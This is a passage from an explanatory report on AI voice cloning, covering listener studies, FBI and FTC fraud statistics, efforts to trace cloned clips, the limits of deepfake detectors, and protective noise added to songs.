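Open-weight models can also remain available after the companies that made them close. VoCloner, one of the services that Proof News tested, used technology from the startup Coqui. Coqui closed in early 2024, but people could still download its XTTS model, which clones a voice from about six seconds of audio.

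### How well listeners recognise a clone

In a study published in 2025, Nadine Lavan's team at Queen Mary University of London played people 80 voices, half of them real and half AI-generated. Listeners judged 58% of the voice clones to be human, compared with 62% of the real voices and 41% of the AI voices that did not copy a particular person. The clones scored close to the real voices mostly because listeners were bad at the task, mistaking more than a third of the real voices for AI.

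In the study that used clones of 220 speakers' voices, participants thought a clone and a genuine recording came from the same speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly identified clones as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In these studies, people judged strangers' voices in quiet conditions. A grandmother who gets a distressed call knows her grandson's voice much better than the participants knew the speakers, and she can ask him a question. But nobody has warned her that the voice might be fake, and a bad phone line can hide its flaws. Both studies tested speech rather than singing, so they provide little evidence about AI covers. The closest evidence for those is the 2023 singing contest, in which even the best system's output sounded less like the singers than genuine recordings did.

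### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives the totals:

| | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) |
| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |

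Distress scams using a relative's cloned voice account for just over $5 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, or less than 1%, according to PPC Land. Investment scams account for $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some of those probably used a celebrity's cloned voice to recommend an investment, but "AI" also covers fake pictures, videos and written messages.

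The FBI warns that the AI figures may be too low. This is especially likely for voices, because a victim fooled by a clone may never learn that it was one. The figures could also include calls that didn't involve AI, since someone who mistook a crying stranger for their daughter may later conclude that the caller used it.

Arguments about voice cloning often cite much larger numbers. The FTC (2026) reports that people lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. The Consumer Federation of America opens its complaint against Speechify with this figure. But the total includes scams by text, email and social media, and the FTC does not say how many involved AI. In March 2025, according to Axios, the agency had no specific data on voice-cloning scams.

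The complaint also cites the growth in government impersonation. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows losses rising from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025, while complaints rose from 17,367 to 32,424. Nearly all of the increase in losses came from the number of complaints, since the average loss per complaint rose only from about $23,400 to about $24,600. Cheap synthetic speech could have helped scammers make more calls, but they would not have needed to clone a real person's voice, since few victims know what a particular tax official sounds like.

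Fraud statistics also leave out most of what a singer might object to on Weights.gg. If a fan makes Swift's voice sing something hateful, Swift is harmed, but nobody loses money to a scammer and there may be nothing to report to the FBI.

### Tracing a clip to its source

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a fraud, a political fake or any other documented harm to a voice model from Weights.gg. Such harm could have gone untraced, because a converted recording normally carries no label naming the model used to make it. Even if an investigator identified the model, the same file might have been on several sites.

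Investigators have had more success identifying the software. The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire are the best-known political voice clone in the United States. The security company Pindrop analysed them and concluded that they most likely came from ElevenLabs, a commercial service, although Weights.gg also had a Biden voice.

Researchers have also tried to identify the person who spoke before the conversion. The tone leakage that annoys hobbyists helps with this because it preserves traces of the original speaker. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) reports equal error rates, meaning the error rate when a system is set to make false matches and miss true ones equally often; guessing gives 50%. Across four conversion programs, two ordinary speaker-recognition systems had rates of 31% to 46%, while a specialised system called TRIDENT had rates of 7% to 12%.

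Poor phone lines make this harder. Another specialised system, Revelio, was tested on voices converted with a program called AGAIN. Its error rate was 6.3% over a good internet call and 9.5% over a telephone line. It ranked the right speaker first 83% of the time on the internet call and 76% on the telephone.

These comparisons did not include RVC, which may leave stronger or weaker traces. The method also needs recordings of the suspects to compare with. It would suit cases where someone speaks through a celebrity's voice, but not ordinary AI covers. If a fan puts Swift's voice on a Johnny Cash song, the original singer is Cash, so even a perfect system would identify him and not the fan.

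### Why detectors do better in the laboratory

Software that detects cloned speech looks for small differences that listeners miss. In *Real-Time Detection of AI-Generated Speech for DeepFake Voice Conversion*, Bird and Lotfi (2023) built a dataset called DEEP-VOICE using the kind of voice models that hobbyists shared on Weights.gg. They searched the AI Hub Discord server for RVC models of eight public figures, including Swift, Biden and Donald Trump, and downloaded them from Hugging Face. They collected about an hour of real speech by the eight and converted each person's recording into the other seven voices, which gave 56 fake tracks.

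They then cut the audio into one-second pieces and described each piece with 26 numbers. One of these, the spectral centroid, measures how bright a sound is. It averaged 2,897 Hz in the fake speech and 2,541 Hz in the real speech, and varied less from one piece to the next in the fakes. No single number separates the two groups reliably, but a program can learn which combinations are typical of each. Their best program classified 99.3% of the pieces correctly.

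Even this accuracy would cause trouble on a phone call. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of genuine seconds, and its mistakes were independent of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in a genuine five-minute call would be

1 − 0.993^300 ≈ 0.88

so 88% of such calls would set it off. Chinchmalatpure, Chinchmalatpure and Chavan (2026), in *Defense Against Synthetic Speech*, suggest averaging the scores over several seconds, or raising the alarm only when enough recent pieces look suspicious. If the detector had to flag at least three seconds out of five, a false alarm in any given five seconds would have a chance of about 3 in a million. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because a noisy line that confuses the detector in one second will probably confuse it in the next.

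More seriously, the test may have been too easy. Neighbouring seconds of a speech have the same speaker, microphone and room. If some are in the training data and others are in the test data, a detector can score well by recognising the recording. Chinchmalatpure and colleagues warn about this leakage and try to keep all pieces of a clip together in either the training or the test data when they know which clip each piece came from. But they mainly use a ready-made table of the DEEP-VOICE measurements, which may not include that information, so their test could have the same weakness.

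Detectors can also learn the wrong clue. If only the real clips have background noise, a detector can identify the fakes by its absence. Bird and Lotfi avoided this by separating the voice from the background, converting the voice, and restoring the original background. But the real recordings apparently did not go through the separation program, so the detector may have learned to recognise traces of separation as well as traces of RVC.

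Compression can erase the differences a detector relies on. In DEEP-VOICE, 85% of the sound energy lies below an average of 4,683 Hz for real speech and 5,271 Hz for fake speech. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies up to about 3,400 Hz, so it cuts off the range where these two values differ. Chinchmalatpure and colleagues write that echo cancellation, automatic volume control and the software that fills gaps in a call can also obscure the evidence.

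New cloning software causes a similar failure. A detector trained on RVC learns the flaws of RVC's decoder, but a model such as F5-TTS produces sound differently. In 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors more broadly, using fakes that had circulated online the year before. For freely available audio detectors, the chance of rating a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip fell by 48% compared with older test sets. Guessing would be right half the time, so a detector that was nearly perfect on the older sets would do little better than chance after a fall of that size. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as the researchers expected human forensic experts to do.

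Chinchmalatpure and colleagues published their work in 2026 but used the 2023 recordings, so it cannot show whether the method works on current clones. A more convincing test would use cloning programs, speakers and phone lines that were all absent from the training data.

### Adding protective noise to songs

Singers can also try to make their recordings harder to clone. SongBsAb, a method Guangke Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, adds faint noise to a song before its release. The noise is designed to mislead voice-analysis software while being hardly noticeable to listeners.

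If someone uses the protected song as the source of a cover, the noise is meant to make the software misread the singing, partly by making the singer seem to be of the other gender. If someone uses the song as a sample of the voice to imitate, the noise is meant to steer the result towards a different voice. The method keeps the noise inaudible by using masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one at a similar pitch. A drum or guitar in the backing track can hide noise that would be obvious in a solo vocal.

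The team tested SongBsAb on five singing conversion systems, with songs in English and Chinese, and found that it disrupted the covers without spoiling the songs for listeners. The team also used several voice encoders to design the noise, to make the protection more likely to work on unfamiliar software.

But the noise can only protect new recordings. Swift has released hundreds of songs without it, and a fan needs three or four of them to train an RVC model. Even a new singer who protected every song could give a radio interview that contains enough clean speech for a zero-shot system to clone their voice. The protection may also be weaker against RVC, which trains on many minutes of a voice, than against systems that copy a short sample.

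People who want to clone a protected voice can also try to clean the protective noise out of the recording. Another 2025 study, *De-AntiFake*, found that existing cleaning methods removed much of the protection, though what remained still made the clones worse. The study also presented a better cleaning method, and singers cannot respond by improving the noise in songs that fans have already downloaded.
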